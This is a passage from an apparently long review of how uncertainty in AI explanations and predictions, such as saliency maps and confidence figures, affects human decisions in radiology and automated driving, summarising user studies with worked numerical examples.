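Researchers have proposed similar displays for mammography. In *Classification offers help for dismissed true-positive CAD marks*, Ridley reports on a two-tier system presented in 2005. One of its developers, Shalom Buchbinder, argued that showing how suspicious the software rated each mark could stop radiologists from dismissing marks that turned out to be cancer. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* describes software that varies the size of each mark with the likelihood of cancer.

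The combined map merges the layers into one image. On the digits with dropout, it beat the ordinary map on both scores. With the Laplace approximation, it had a higher AUC but a lower relevance mass, so the improvement isn't guaranteed. Zhao, Li and Berger offer some indirect support for graded colours. When a map fitted the object fairly well, people accepted more views drawn as heatmaps or contour lines than as plain masks, apparently because they could ignore the fainter parts. It is still a conjecture that radiologists would use faint colours to prioritise regions rather than dismiss them.

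A developer could also hide the second map until the doctor asks for it, but doctors may rarely ask. Kunar had 20 students with no medical training search mammograms for cancers. When the marks were optional, the students used them on only 34% of the images. AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts* describes a Dutch system that reveals a mark only when the radiologist queries that spot. This avoids clutter and may help her interpret something she has noticed, but it can't alert her to a lesion she has overlooked.

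When a map appears may matter as much as which map is shown. In a second experiment, Kunar compared marks shown with the mammogram and marks shown only after participants had searched it. The later marks led to fewer missed cancers without more false alarms. If the same holds for saliency maps, a radiologist should read the scan first and then see the cautious and risky layers. She would then have already searched the areas that the cautious map leaves blank, though she might search less carefully if she knew the maps were coming. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues that found signs of this. Readers who expected marks to follow looked at less of the image on their first search than readers who had no marks.

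## Explanation uncertainty compared with a stated confidence in the prediction

A confidence figure such as "82% sure" takes about a second to read, while a map with a cautious and a risky layer takes much longer. Sceptics would show doctors only the figure. The map is worth the extra time only if its stability gives a radiologist information that the figure doesn't.

### What stability could add to "82% sure"

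Explanation uncertainty and stated confidence will often agree, because both can come from the same sampled networks. Suppose a hospital samples ten networks and reports their average confidence. In one invented case, six networks are 95% sure that an X-ray shows a lesion and mark a faint shadow, while the other four put the chance at 20% and mark a rib. The average confidence is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 20% = 65%, and the maps also differ between networks. A radiologist who has seen the 65% learns little more from the differences between the maps. Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps were more accurate when the network was more confident, which also suggests some overlap.

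Explanation uncertainty adds information to the stated confidence when the networks reach the same answer from different evidence, as in the earlier example of the nodule and the hospital marker. If all ten networks are 82% sure of a lesion, their average confidence is 82% even when six rely on the nodule and four on the marker, so only the maps can show this difference.

Even then, the split should affect her decision only if such answers are wrong more often than other answers with the same confidence. Take 100 answers at 82% confidence, of which 82 are right, and suppose that 30 of them come with an unstable map:

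| | Answers | Right, if unstable maps signal errors | Right, if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable map | 70 | 64 (91%) | 57.4 (82%) |
| Unstable map | 30 | 18 (60%) | 24.6 (82%) |

Suppose the radiologist, on her own, would be right in 75% of cases, whether the map is stable or unstable. If she always follows the network, she gets 82 cases right. If she follows it only when the map is stable, and otherwise uses her own judgement, she gets 64 + 22.5 = 86.5 right on average when unstable maps signal errors. When they don't, she gets 57.4 + 22.5 = 79.9, fewer than if she had relied on the confidence figure alone. Researchers would have to compare stable and unstable maps at the same level of confidence to find out which column is closer to the truth.

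### Guessing salaries with and without explanations

Several experiments have compared confidence figures with ordinary explanations, which don't show their own uncertainty. In *Why not both?*, Papantonis and Belle (2023) gave 112 crowd workers eight facts about a person, such as age, education and occupation, and asked them to guess whether that person earned more than $100,000 a year. Each participant judged 16 people, first alone and then with help from a model that was right in 75% of the chosen cases.

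One group saw only the model's answer, and a second also saw its confidence. A third saw the answer, the confidence and the model's success rate for each of the two possible answers. The fourth saw all of this plus two bar charts showing how much each fact counted in this person's case and on average.

The three groups that saw the confidence all scored significantly above the model's 75%, while the group that saw only the answer did not. Adding the success rates or the bar charts did not improve accuracy further. However, the third and fourth groups had started out more accurate, so they had less room to improve, and their gains from the help were not statistically significant.

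Explanations improved understanding. In a test afterwards, 64.3% of the participants who had seen the bar charts could pick the fact that mattered most to the model's answer about a particular person, compared with none in the other groups. Those who had seen the charts were also better at predicting the model's answers and at saying what would change them. They were no better at spotting its errors, but only two questions tested this. When participants and the model were both confident, participants with explanations became significantly less accurate after seeing the help, which Papantonis and Belle interpret as slight over-reliance.

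Trust ratings showed a different pattern from the decisions. Participants who saw explanations trusted high-confidence answers 8.4% more than low-confidence ones, compared with 6.3% for those who saw only the confidence. Participants' accuracy gives no sign that explanations helped them use the confidence figure, though a researcher who measured only trust might have concluded otherwise.

The success rates come closest to a display of explanation uncertainty, because they indicate how far to believe another piece of information. The screen gave the model's success rate as 91% when it predicted a lower salary and 59% when it predicted a higher one. The researchers looked at cases in which an unsure participant disagreed with a confident model:

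| Model's answer | Switched, with confidence only | Switched, with success rates too |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $100,000 | 60% | 89% |
| More than $100,000 | 57% | 41% |

People seem able to discount a confidence figure when they learn that it is unreliable. But there were too few of these cases to test this properly, and the rates may have been mislabeled. The paper defines them as the share of people in each income group whom the model classified correctly, while the screen described them as the share of the model's answers that were right.

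Papantonis and Belle suggest that telling users how robust an explanation is would make them more sceptical and reduce over-reliance. They did not test this. The wine study showed people how uncertain an explanation was, with no measurable benefit, but it included no wrong advice for a sceptical user to reject.

### Heatmaps before and after a diagnosis

Radiographers take X-rays and, with extra training, also report on them. In a 2025 experiment, Rainey and colleagues measured the accuracy of radiographers and students at three points. Participants first judged the X-rays without AI, then saw a heatmap, and finally saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence as a percentage.

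| Accuracy | Alone | After the heatmap | After the diagnosis and percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

When the AI was right, the heatmap made no difference, and the whole gain came with the diagnosis. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell slightly at each step. The heatmap did the most damage in examinations that really showed an abnormality. There, accuracy fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after the heatmap and rose to 72.4% after the diagnosis. (A table in the paper gives somewhat different figures with the same pattern.)

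The study's design can't establish that the confidence figure caused this gain. Participants always saw the heatmap first, without the AI's diagnosis, much as in the prostate pilot, so they had to guess the diagnosis from the heatmap. They had also looked at all the images again by the time they saw the diagnosis. Because the diagnosis always came with its confidence percentage, the gain may have come entirely from the diagnosis.

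In the four cases that the paper illustrates, the AI's stated confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right. The AI was wrong at 99.3% and 65.2% confidence, and right at 97.0% and 83.6%. A radiographer who followed only answers above 80% would have avoided the mistake at 65.2% but accepted the one at 99.3%.

Students were more easily swayed than qualified radiographers. They said the heatmap changed their mind in 23.5% of cases, compared with 14.3% for radiographers, and the AI's diagnosis did so in 32.7%, compared with 19.3%. When the AI was wrong, the feedback as a whole lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 points and radiographers' by 4.3.

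Specialists may hardly respond to AI output at all. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 12 radiographers who write diagnostic reports. Each judged 18 examinations and saw the AI's heatmaps, then its yes-or-no diagnosis, apparently without a confidence percentage. They said the AI would change their mind in only two of 216 responses, and that it might in another 35.

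These specialists trusted the AI more when it agreed with them. The correlation was 0.58 for agreement with the heatmap and 0.37 for agreement with the diagnosis. But trust had practically no correlation with how willing they were to change their minds, so a display that raised their trust might not have changed any of their diagnoses.

The heatmaps would also have been a poor warning that the AI was wrong. In 66 of the 144 responses in which a radiographer had seen an abnormality, the heatmap marked none of the places the radiographer had identified. Yet the AI's diagnosis matched the radiographers' majority view in 26 of the 30 examinations, so a radiographer who rejected the AI whenever its heatmap missed would have rejected many diagnoses that colleagues considered right.

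### Certainty together with a plausible heatmap

Radiologists in breast imaging have described how they weigh a confidence figure against a heatmap. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2022), four radiologists assessed 200 mammograms with suspicious lesions, which biopsies had shown to be malignant in 99 cases and benign in 101. They classified each lesion without AI help, then saw a neural network's heatmap, and then also saw the network's prediction and its certainty.

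| What the radiologists saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mammogram only | 75.0% |
| Heatmap | 75.3% |
| Heatmap, prediction and certainty | 77.8% |

Only the full display brought a significant improvement, and barely so (p = 0.045). The radiologists could not have achieved it by copying the network, which recognised 76% of the malignant lesions and 70% of the benign ones, or about 73% overall, slightly below what they managed alone. They must have had some success in choosing when to follow it. In total they changed about 85 classifications, nearly two thirds of them correctly. However, when they changed one based on the heatmap alone, they were wrong 55% of the time.

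All four said that both the prediction and its certainty affected their trust. They reported that a certainty of 70% to 80% with a plausible heatmap led them to revise their first decision. They seem to have used the certainty to decide whether to consider the network's prediction, and the heatmap to check that the prediction was based on a sensible region. Three of the four valued the heatmap for this quality control.

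This routine could go wrong in the invented case with the nodule and the hospital marker. The certainty of 82% is high enough, and if the hospital's own network is one of the six that rely on the nodule, the heatmap is plausible too. The radiologist would not see that four equally confident networks used the marker. Displaying the map's stability could reveal this. But these radiologists judged maps by whether they looked plausible, and it is an open question whether they would reject a plausible map because it was unstable.

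The radiologists' account is also the only evidence that the heatmap contributed to the final result, because Jungmann and colleagues had no condition that showed the prediction and certainty without a heatmap. The heatmap may therefore have contributed nothing to the 2.5 points gained in the last step. The certainty was the probability that the network assigned to its answer, and the paper does not report whether answers with a certainty of 70% or 80% were right that often.

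### Ratings without decisions

People tend to view combined displays favourably. In *The Effect of Explainable AI and Uncertainty Quantification on Medical Students' Perspectives*, Toh, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied the attitudes of 131 medical students in Singapore and China towards AI for cancer screening, but not their decisions when using it. They report that explanations and uncertainty estimates made the AI more usable, but that students needed the explanations to be clinically relevant and the uncertainty to be put in context. A confidence figure of 82% with no guidance on how to handle the remaining uncertainty would presumably not be enough for them.

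People may also judge a display of uncertainty by how much uncertainty it shows. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, asked 196 people to rate systems that read handwritten digits. One group saw only accuracy figures, while the other also saw a picture of which digits each system was unsure about, with examples. The picture made no significant difference to trust or satisfaction. The researchers call a difference in mistrust significant, but its p-value of 0.070 is above their threshold of 0.05.

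Participants who saw the picture compared two systems with identical accuracy figures and gave more trust to the one with fewer uncertain digits. When asked what decided their rating, 36 cited the number of certain or uncertain points, and 29 cited whether the labels made sense for the individual digits. A radiologist who judged a map by its number of uncertain points would prefer whichever system displayed less uncertainty. That would reward manufacturers for sampling networks that hardly differ, since such networks produce less displayed uncertainty.

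### One figure for the answer or a mark on every word

A confidence figure covers a whole answer, while a saliency map can show uncertainty separately for every pixel. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested how much this level of detail matters in text from a language model. They gave 192 people without medical training eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from the model, and four of the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

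One group saw no uncertainty information. A second saw a single uncertainty bar for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the model's arguments with a number for each, and a fourth saw each word shaded red according to the model's uncertainty when generating it.

| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with the AI | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| For the whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |
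| For each argument | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| For each word | 73.0% | 64.8% |

Only the marks on single words changed agreement significantly. They were meant to make people more careful, but they raised agreement with right answers from 82.7% to 88.6% and with wrong answers from 51.7% to 57.3%, about six points each. (Another set of estimates in the paper puts the rise for wrong answers at 11 points.) With as many wrong answers as right ones, the two effects on accuracy cancel out, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

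Participants who saw figures for each argument clicked on links in 31.8% of cases, compared with 55.7% in the group without uncertainty, and searched the web less. They seem to have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking the answer. Both they and the participants who saw a single bar were less sure of their own answers than the group without uncertainty. The word marks did not have this effect.

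The displays differed in more than their level of detail. The marks on words came from the probabilities with which the model had chosen those words, while the other figures came from prompting the model to state its confidence. The researchers also drew each kind differently, arguing that each level calls for its own method. The results therefore compare three complete designs, and the colouring may have mattered as much as the level of detail.

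The experiment concerned the uncertainty of text answers, so it is only suggestive about saliency maps. Agreement may have been higher because a few red words made the unmarked ones look verified. Marking a few uncertain patches on a heatmap could likewise make the rest look dependable to a radiologist. Both kinds of marks can also flag a spot where nothing is wrong with the answer. A model may be uncertain between synonyms in a true sentence, and sampled networks may differ on which pixels of a real lesion matter most.

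Coarser marks, such as one stability figure for each lobe of the lung, would be easier to read. But the figures for each argument had a similar level of detail, and they discouraged people from checking. The closest equivalent for a radiologist would be studying the lobe figures instead of the lungs.

### The comparison that is missing

The experiments with radiographers, radiologists and salary guesses used these displays:

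| Study | Answer alone | Answer and confidence | Map alone, without the answer | Answer, confidence and explanation | Explanation with its uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papantonis and Belle | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Rainey and colleagues (2025) | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rainey and colleagues (2024) | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Jungmann and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

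None of these studies can show whether a map's stability is worth adding to a stated confidence such as "82% sure". That would take an experiment in which readers judge the same cases with the model's answer and either its confidence, a map, or the same map with its uncertainty. If readers did better with the uncertainty added to the map than with the map alone, but no better than with the confidence figure, a hospital could save its radiologists' time by showing the figure. A fourth display, with both the figure and the map with its uncertainty, would test whether the map adds anything to the figure.

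Such an experiment would need about 3,100 independent decisions for each display to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 75% to 78%, roughly the gain that Jungmann and colleagues found. Their four radiologists made 800. If the model were right in 80% of cases, only about 620 of the 3,100 decisions would involve wrong advice, enough to detect a difference of about 8 percentage points in how often readers rejected that advice.

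The choice of cases would matter as much as their number. In a random sample, confidence in the prediction and stability of the explanation map might agree so often that the displays would rarely lead to different decisions. Researchers would need to include enough confident predictions with unstable maps, some correct and some wrong.

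## Uncertainty and faulty explanations in driving

Whether a display of uncertainty is useful in an automated car depends on who is looking at it and how much time they have. A driver who has to take over from a partly automated car may have only a few seconds. A passenger in a fully automated car has the whole journey, but little to decide except whether to ride in it again. A remote operator helping a stranded car can take a minute or two if it has stopped somewhere safe. An engineer reviewing video of a crash can take weeks.

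No published driving experiment appears to have shown participants how much a saliency map varies. *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier displays of uncertainty in automated vehicles, which used bars, percentages, colours and simple symbols. None of them concerned saliency maps. The evidence from driving therefore comes from related displays. Some show the car's overall uncertainty, which is closer to prediction confidence than to explanation uncertainty. Others explain in words or pictures what the car has detected and why it acts as it does.

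The engineer probably benefits most from explanation uncertainty. In the earlier example of the braking car, most of the sampled networks relied on the pedestrian, but some relied on the brake lights of the car ahead. An engineer who sees this split can erase the brake lights from the recording and check whether the network in the car still brakes. A driver has no time for that. If one map takes 20 milliseconds to compute, 100 maps take two seconds, during which a car at 70 mph travels about 63 metres. Faster hardware would shorten the wait, but the driver would still need time to read the result.

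### Bars in the snow and a heartbeat in the fog

In *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration*, Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) tested 59 drivers in a simulated automated car in snow. One group saw seven bars on the instrument panel that indicated how well the car could cope, and the other saw none. The drivers who saw the bars spent more time looking away from the road but took over faster when they had to. They also trusted the car less.

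This combination seems odd, since people who trust a car less would normally watch the road more. The bars may have helped drivers choose when to look away. For example, a driver can read a message when she sees six bars and watch the road if they drop to two. She may then look away more overall and still be ready to take over when necessary.

Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, in *Automation Transparency*, tested a more detailed display on 34 people in a mock-up Land Rover. For 20 minutes, the simulated car drove itself along a British motorway at 70 mph while the drivers did a visual search task on a tablet. Visibility in the fog varied between about 90 metres and a kilometre. The researchers treated fog as a source of uncertainty because it scatters the light pulses that some cars use to measure distance. One group also saw a stylised heartbeat on the instrument panel, with a number that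 rose from 50 beats per minute in clear air to 140 in the thickest fog. At the end, in thick fog, the car asked the driver to take control 7 seconds before it would have hit a stopped vehicle.

| | No display | Heartbeat display |
|---|---|---|
| First reaction to the request | 2.4 s | 2.1 s |
| Shortest time to collision | 1.6 s | 2.8 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 2.5 m/s² | 1.6 m/s² |

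The shortest time to collision measures how close the driver came to a crash, in seconds, at the speeds of that moment. The drivers with the heartbeat kept a larger safety margin and swerved less sharply. The difference in reaction time could easily be due to chance, so they probably did better because they already knew what was around them. When the researchers froze the simulation halfway through and asked about the traffic, these drivers gave more correct answers. Because there were so few participants, the gain of 1.1 seconds has a margin of error of about one second.

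The heartbeat display also changed where drivers looked. In the last 40 seconds before the request, when the fog was thickest, drivers with the display spent 22 percentage points less of their time looking at the tablet and 22 points more looking at the road than in the previous 40 seconds. Drivers without it did not significantly change how they divided their attention. Trust in the car fell with visibility only among drivers with the display. The others trusted the car about as much in thick fog as in clear air, even though they could see the fog through the windscreen. Drivers apparently don't realise on their own that fog affects a car's sensors.

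In this study, drivers' reported trust correlated with their behaviour. A driver who rated her trust 50 points higher on the 100-point scale solved about three more search tasks a minute.

Participants with the display reported much more effort than the other group, though the other workload questions showed no significant differences. They particularly disliked having to keep checking the heartbeat, and they spent 12% of their time before the takeover request looking at it. They also solved fewer search tasks than the other group, even in clear air, when the display showed no reason to worry. Kunze and colleagues suggest moving the information to the edge of the driver's vision. If a single number needs this much attention, a saliency map with a cautious and a risky layer may need even more.

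Both simulator studies support showing the car's uncertainty, but the car in the fog study failed only once, when the displayed heartbeat was at its fastest. The study therefore did not test a failure while the heartbeat was slow. A failure in clear air, with the display at 50 beats per minute, would be like a model misreading an X-ray with high confidence. A driver who relaxes whenever the heartbeat is slow would be less prepared for that failure than a driver without a display. The drivers in the fog showed no sign of relaxing, but the drivers in the snow looked away more.

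Studies disagree about whether uncertainty displays raise or lower trust. Beller and colleagues showed a schematic uncertain face on the instrument panel in unclear situations, and trust rose. Peintner and colleagues used bars or percentages, and trust fell, as it did in the snow. Jansen and colleagues suggest that bars may lower trust because they don't show what the car is unsure about. Timing could also explain the difference, since the face appeared only in unclear situations, whereas bars are a constant reminder that the car can fail. Neither explanation shows whether trust should have risen or fallen.

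In *Uncertainty feedback as component in the interaction design for highly automated vehicles*, Heesen and Baumann (2013) compared conventional alarms, which warn the driver only when she needs to intervene, with continuous information about uncertainty. They report that the continuous information gave drivers a more accurate understanding of the system and better-adjusted trust.

### Coloured paths for passengers

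Passengers don't have to be ready to take over, so researchers mostly ask them how they feel about the car. In *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) drew paths on the road to show where the car and the vehicles around it would go next. The end of a path is less certain than the beginning, and they tried three ways of showing this: a colour change from blue to red, a gradual fade, and a cone that widens with distance.

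They first showed 280 Americans a two-minute video of a simulated city drive. Each person saw one of 12 designs or a version without any paths. Ten of the designs showed uncertainty in at least one of these ways and two did not, so comparing them isolates the effect of showing uncertainty. The researchers detected no such effect, and the 13 versions did not differ significantly in trust, perceived safety or mental workload. However, each version had only about 20 viewers, so the researchers could have missed a small effect.

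In a second study, another 238 people watched nearly seven minutes of real traffic. Some saw only the car's own planned path, some saw only the predicted paths of other vehicles, and some saw both or neither. Average trust was 3.71 out of 5 with the car's own path shown and 3.41 without it. According to the abstract, the predicted paths improved perceived safety, but the difference was not significant in the paper's tests. Every path was coloured by its certainty, so the gain in trust could come from seeing the path rather than from seeing how certain it was.

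People who saw the predicted paths of other vehicles rated the car's steering at 6.0 out of 7, compared with 5.1 for people who saw no paths, and its braking and acceleration at 5.6, compared with 4.9. But a human had driven the car, and Colley and colleagues calculated the paths afterwards and added them to the recording. The overlay therefore raised people's opinion of the automated driving even though the car had not driven itself.

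The paths also left out much of the uncertainty. For each vehicle, the software predicted six possible movements over the next three seconds, but to avoid clutter, the researchers drew only the most likely one. If the software gave a 55% chance that an oncoming car would go straight and a 45% chance that it would turn across the road, the passenger would see only a line going straight. The median map hid the hospital marker in the same way.

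Jansen and colleagues studied what happens when people see such displays repeatedly. On each of three days, 50 people watched one video of a morning commute and one of an evening commute. The display coloured road users and traffic signs by type, and an icon above each pedestrian showed the car's prediction of whether that person would cross. It gave no uncertainty figures, but viewers could see the software's limits from its mistakes, such as a badly fitting outline or a wrong icon.

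Trust and perceived safety rose over the three days, perhaps only because people got used to the videos. Inconsistent outlines and icons caused mixed reactions, and the researchers conclude that the display needs to be more stable. Greater stability would be an improvement if it came from better pedestrian detection. If a designer only smoothed the outlines, passengers would lose their one sign that the car had trouble seeing someone.

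The evidence is less clear on whether seeing a car's uncertainty or mistakes makes people anxious. In the fog study, drivers given the heartbeat signal reported no more frustration than the others, and their own heart rates did not differ. One viewer of the coloured paths wrote that the colours made them doubt whether the car could drive at all. Colley and colleagues accept that the display might make some users nervous, but consider this desirable for people who had trusted the car too much. Jansen and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Omeiza and colleagues, in which explanations of why a car acted helped people predict its actions but did not directly increase their trust.

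### A car that drives well and explains badly

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) tested wrong explanations in *What Did My Car Say?*. Their 232 American participants, many of them students, watched short videos of a simulated automated car in situations such as a pedestrian stepping into the road or a flat tyre at high speed. The car explained each action aloud and in dashboard text. Each person saw nine situations, and each situation came in three versions with identical driving.

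In the accurate version, the car might announce, "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." In the version with a wrong reason, it still announced that it was braking, but gave a cyclist as the reason. In the version with both a wrong action and a wrong reason, it announced that it was merging right because of a cyclist, when it was slowing down for the pedestrian. The researchers checked whether the car drove correctly and lawfully in each of the 27 situations, and dropped the three in which it did not.

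| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Would rather rely on the car than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |

Every difference between the three versions is statistically significant. People were less satisfied with wrong explanations, and their confidence in the car's driving also fell by almost half, even though they had watched the same driving each time. Confidence was about another half a point lower when the announced action would have caused a crash than when it would only have led to a wrong turn.

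Afterwards, participants said that the accuracy of the explanations had mattered more to their decisions than how well the car drove, perhaps partly because the explanations were what changed from video to video. The coloured paths, by contrast, improved people's opinion of the driving, even though it was the same in every version. In both studies, people judged the driving partly by what was on the display.

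Since the car made no mistakes in these videos, every wish to take control was under-reliance. 63% of answers favoured taking control when the explanations were accurate, and 84% did when they gave a wrong action and reason. People were more inclined to take control in situations they considered dangerous, but less inclined in situations they considered difficult to drive in, perhaps because they doubted they could do better themselves.

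Each person in the study saw every situation three times, so a wrong explanation stood out against the right one, which wouldn't happen on a real road. Nobody actually took over a car. There was also no version without explanations, so we can't tell whether a wrong explanation is worse than none. Jansen and colleagues cite an experiment by Ha and colleagues in which people preferred no explanation in high-risk situations. Participants' general trust in automated vehicles did not fall significantly over the session, so they seem to have held the errors against the car in the video rather than against automated cars as a whole.

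### When a wrong explanation is a reason for distrust

A passenger who loses confidence in a car after a wrong explanation may be reasonable, depending on whether the car's explanations and its driving rely on the same software. If an explanation calls a pedestrian a cyclist because that software misidentified her in the camera images, the mistake can also affect the driving. Cyclists move faster, so the car may predict the wrong position for her a second later. If a separate program writes the explanations and has only chosen the wrong word, the driving is unaffected.

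Suppose a car misperceives its surroundings in 20 of every 1,000 situations. In one design, the explanations come from the same perception system and are wrong in 90% of the situations the car misperceives and 5% of the others. In another design, a separate program writes the explanations and gets 5% of them wrong, whether or not the car misperceives the situation.

| Wrong explanations in 1,000 situations | Shared perception | Separate program |
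|---|---|---|
| When the car has misperceived (20 situations) | 18 | 1 |
| When it has not (980 situations) | 49 | 49 |
| Share that signal a real problem | 27% | 2% |

In a car whose driving and explanations share the same perception, a wrong explanation raises the chance of a real problem from 2% to 27%. In a car where a separate program writes the explanations, the same wrong sentence on the dashboard leaves the chance at 2%, and a passenger who becomes wary has lost confidence for no good reason.

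In the terms used for saliency maps, the first car's explanation is faithful because it matches what the car perceived, even though the car perceived the scene incorrectly. The second car perceived the scene correctly, but its explanation is unfaithful because it doesn't match that perception. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that designers could give the driving and the explanations separate status indicators, to reassure passengers that the car can still drive when an explanation fails. They add that separate indicators would be misleading if the two systems are connected.

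Even with a 27% chance of a problem, it would usually be better for the passenger to look at the road, as the drivers in the fog did when the heartbeat quickened, than to take control immediately. A sudden takeover is itself risky, and Kaufman and colleagues warn that people who lose trust may take over at the wrong moment. The study of wrong explanations asked people only whether they would take control, not whether they would pay more attention.

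These results are also relevant to saliency maps that show their variability. A passenger who sees the marked area jump from a pedestrian to a parked car and back may conclude that the car drives badly. Her distrust would be justified if the networks really disagree about what to brake for, but it would again be undue if the variation comes only from the explanation method. Nobody has tested this with passengers, but people who rated a car lower for saying "cyclist" instead of "pedestrian" would probably not ignore a map that kept changing.

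### Uncertainty inside an explanation model

In the driving research, the closest work to explanation uncertainty may be a model that attaches an uncertainty to each reason it gives. *Improving Explainable Object-induced Model through Uncertainty for Automated Vehicles* (Ling, Wan and colleagues, 2024) builds on a network that picks out the most important objects in a photograph of a road. From these, the network predicts which of four actions (forward, stop, left and right) are possible, sometimes several at once, and which of 21 reasons apply, such as a red light or an obstacle ahead.

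The original network gave each action and each reason a probability. Ling and colleagues changed it to estimate how much evidence there is for and against each one:

uncertainty = 2 / (evidence for + evidence against + 2)

With 3 units of evidence for stopping and none against, the uncertainty is 2/5, or 0.4. With no evidence at all, it is 1. The probability of an action is the evidence for it plus 1, divided by the total evidence plus 2. In the first case, the probability of stopping is therefore 4/5, or 80%.

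Measuring uncertainty by the amount of evidence separates two situations that have the same plain confidence figure. If the network has 30 units of evidence for stopping and 30 against, the probability is 50% and the uncertainty is only 0.03, because there is plenty of evidence, even though it conflicts. With no evidence, the probability is also 50%, but the uncertainty is 1. A driver might watch the road in both cases, but an engineer would treat them differently, because the network needs more training images of the second kind of scene, while more images may not help with the first.

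The researchers used the uncertainty to improve training, not to inform a driver. They gave more weight to images on which the network was wrong or lacked evidence, and less to images that seemed too ambiguous or too poor to learn from. They then tested several combinations of training changes on 2,236 photographs. The last column shows the combination with the highest F1 scores:

| | Original network | With uncertainty | With the best combination of training changes |
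|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score for actions | 0.665 | 0.707 | 0.727 |
| F1 score for reasons | 0.452 | 0.595 | 0.603 |
| Stated reasons that were right | 71.2% | 65.7% | 60.6% |
| Right reasons that the network stated | 40.6% | 61.3% | 67.3% |

The F1 scores improved, and most of the gain for reasons came from including uncertainty at all. But the new networks improved mainly by giving more reasons, and a larger share of their reasons were wrong. As a rough estimate, for every 100 right reasons, the original network would have found about 41 and added about 16 wrong ones, while the version in the last column would have found 67 and added about 44 wrong ones. These figures need some caution because the paper also reports that only 27% of that version's chosen actions were right, which is too low to produce an F1 score of 0.727.

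This counts as progress under an F1 score, which goes up when a network finds more of the right reasons. But the participants who heard wrong explanations lost confidence in a car that drove perfectly, so people might trust a car less if its network gives more right reasons but almost three times as many wrong ones. A developer could use the uncertainty to prevent this by having the car state only reasons backed by good evidence. Ling and colleagues did not test such a threshold, and no drivers or passengers took part in their study. They also note that their network isn't ready for use in a car and handles single photographs, not video.

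### Driving compared with medicine

A driver has far less time than a radiologist, but she can often check an explanation more easily:

| | Driver asked to take over | Passenger | Radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | About 7 seconds | The journey | Often half a minute or more per X-ray |
| Training needed to spot a wrong explanation | Little, if she can see the road | Little, if she can see the road | Years |
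| Result of needless doubt | A sudden, unnecessary takeover | She avoids a safe car | A second look, sometimes another test |

Drivers have too little time in an emergency to use most of what a saliency map could offer. In the fog study, they took more than two of their seven seconds to first move the wheel or pedals. Participants in Kayser and colleagues' study spent over half a minute on each X-ray, so they could have taken a few more seconds to compare two layers of a map. A driver can use such information only if she has taken it in before the emergency, which seems to be how the heartbeat display worked.

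Kaufman and colleagues point out that almost anyone can see that a car has mistaken a pedestrian for a cyclist, but noticing a mistake in a medical diagnosis takes expertise. Consistent with this, their participants reacted strongly to wrong explanations, whereas the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study followed a biased model despite its suspicious heatmaps. Explanations may work only when people can check them. Jansen and colleagues cite a study by Woide and colleagues in which a display of detected vehicles built trust only when people could compare it with the road.

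But this advantage doesn't extend to every faulty explanation. A passenger can see that there is no cyclist, but if the car brakes near a pedestrian and gives the pedestrian as the reason, she can't tell if it was actually reacting to the brake lights ahead. A radiologist looking at a plausible map has the same problem. The advantage also disappears when the driver can't see, which may be when she most needs help. In the fog study, the car requested help when the stopped vehicle was about 220 metres away, but visibility was about 90 metres, so the drivers had to start reacting before they could check what was ahead.

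Expertise also differs between the two fields. Radiologists are trained to read the image, so they can judge the model's answer. Most adults can judge traffic to some extent, but few know how an automated car works. In the study of wrong explanations, people who said they knew more about automated vehicles rated the car higher on average. Because the car always drove well, the study can't show whether they would also have been better at recognising a car that drove badly.

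Needless doubt takes up a radiologist's time and sometimes leads to another scan or a biopsy for the patient. The radiologist can usually put the image aside, ask a colleague or wait for more tests. A driver can't pause a car at 70 mph, and an unnecessary swerve can cause a crash. For a passenger, the harm from distrust builds up over many journeys. If the automated car is safer than her own driving, she adds a small risk each time she drives herself instead.

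False alarms would also be much more common on the road than the simulator studies suggest. In the fog simulation, the car failed after 20 minutes, and Kunze and colleagues acknowledge that a real car would fail less often. Suppose a car needs its driver in one minute out of every 10,000, and its display shows high uncertainty in one out of every 100 minutes when nothing goes wrong. Even if the display never missed a failure, it would give about 100 false alarms for each correct warning.

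Looking up from a phone 100 times to avoid a crash is a small burden, but taking over the driving 100 times is a large one. Drivers may also stop looking up after the first few dozen times. Kunze and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who had to monitor a visual uncertainty display for a long time began to miss changes in it.
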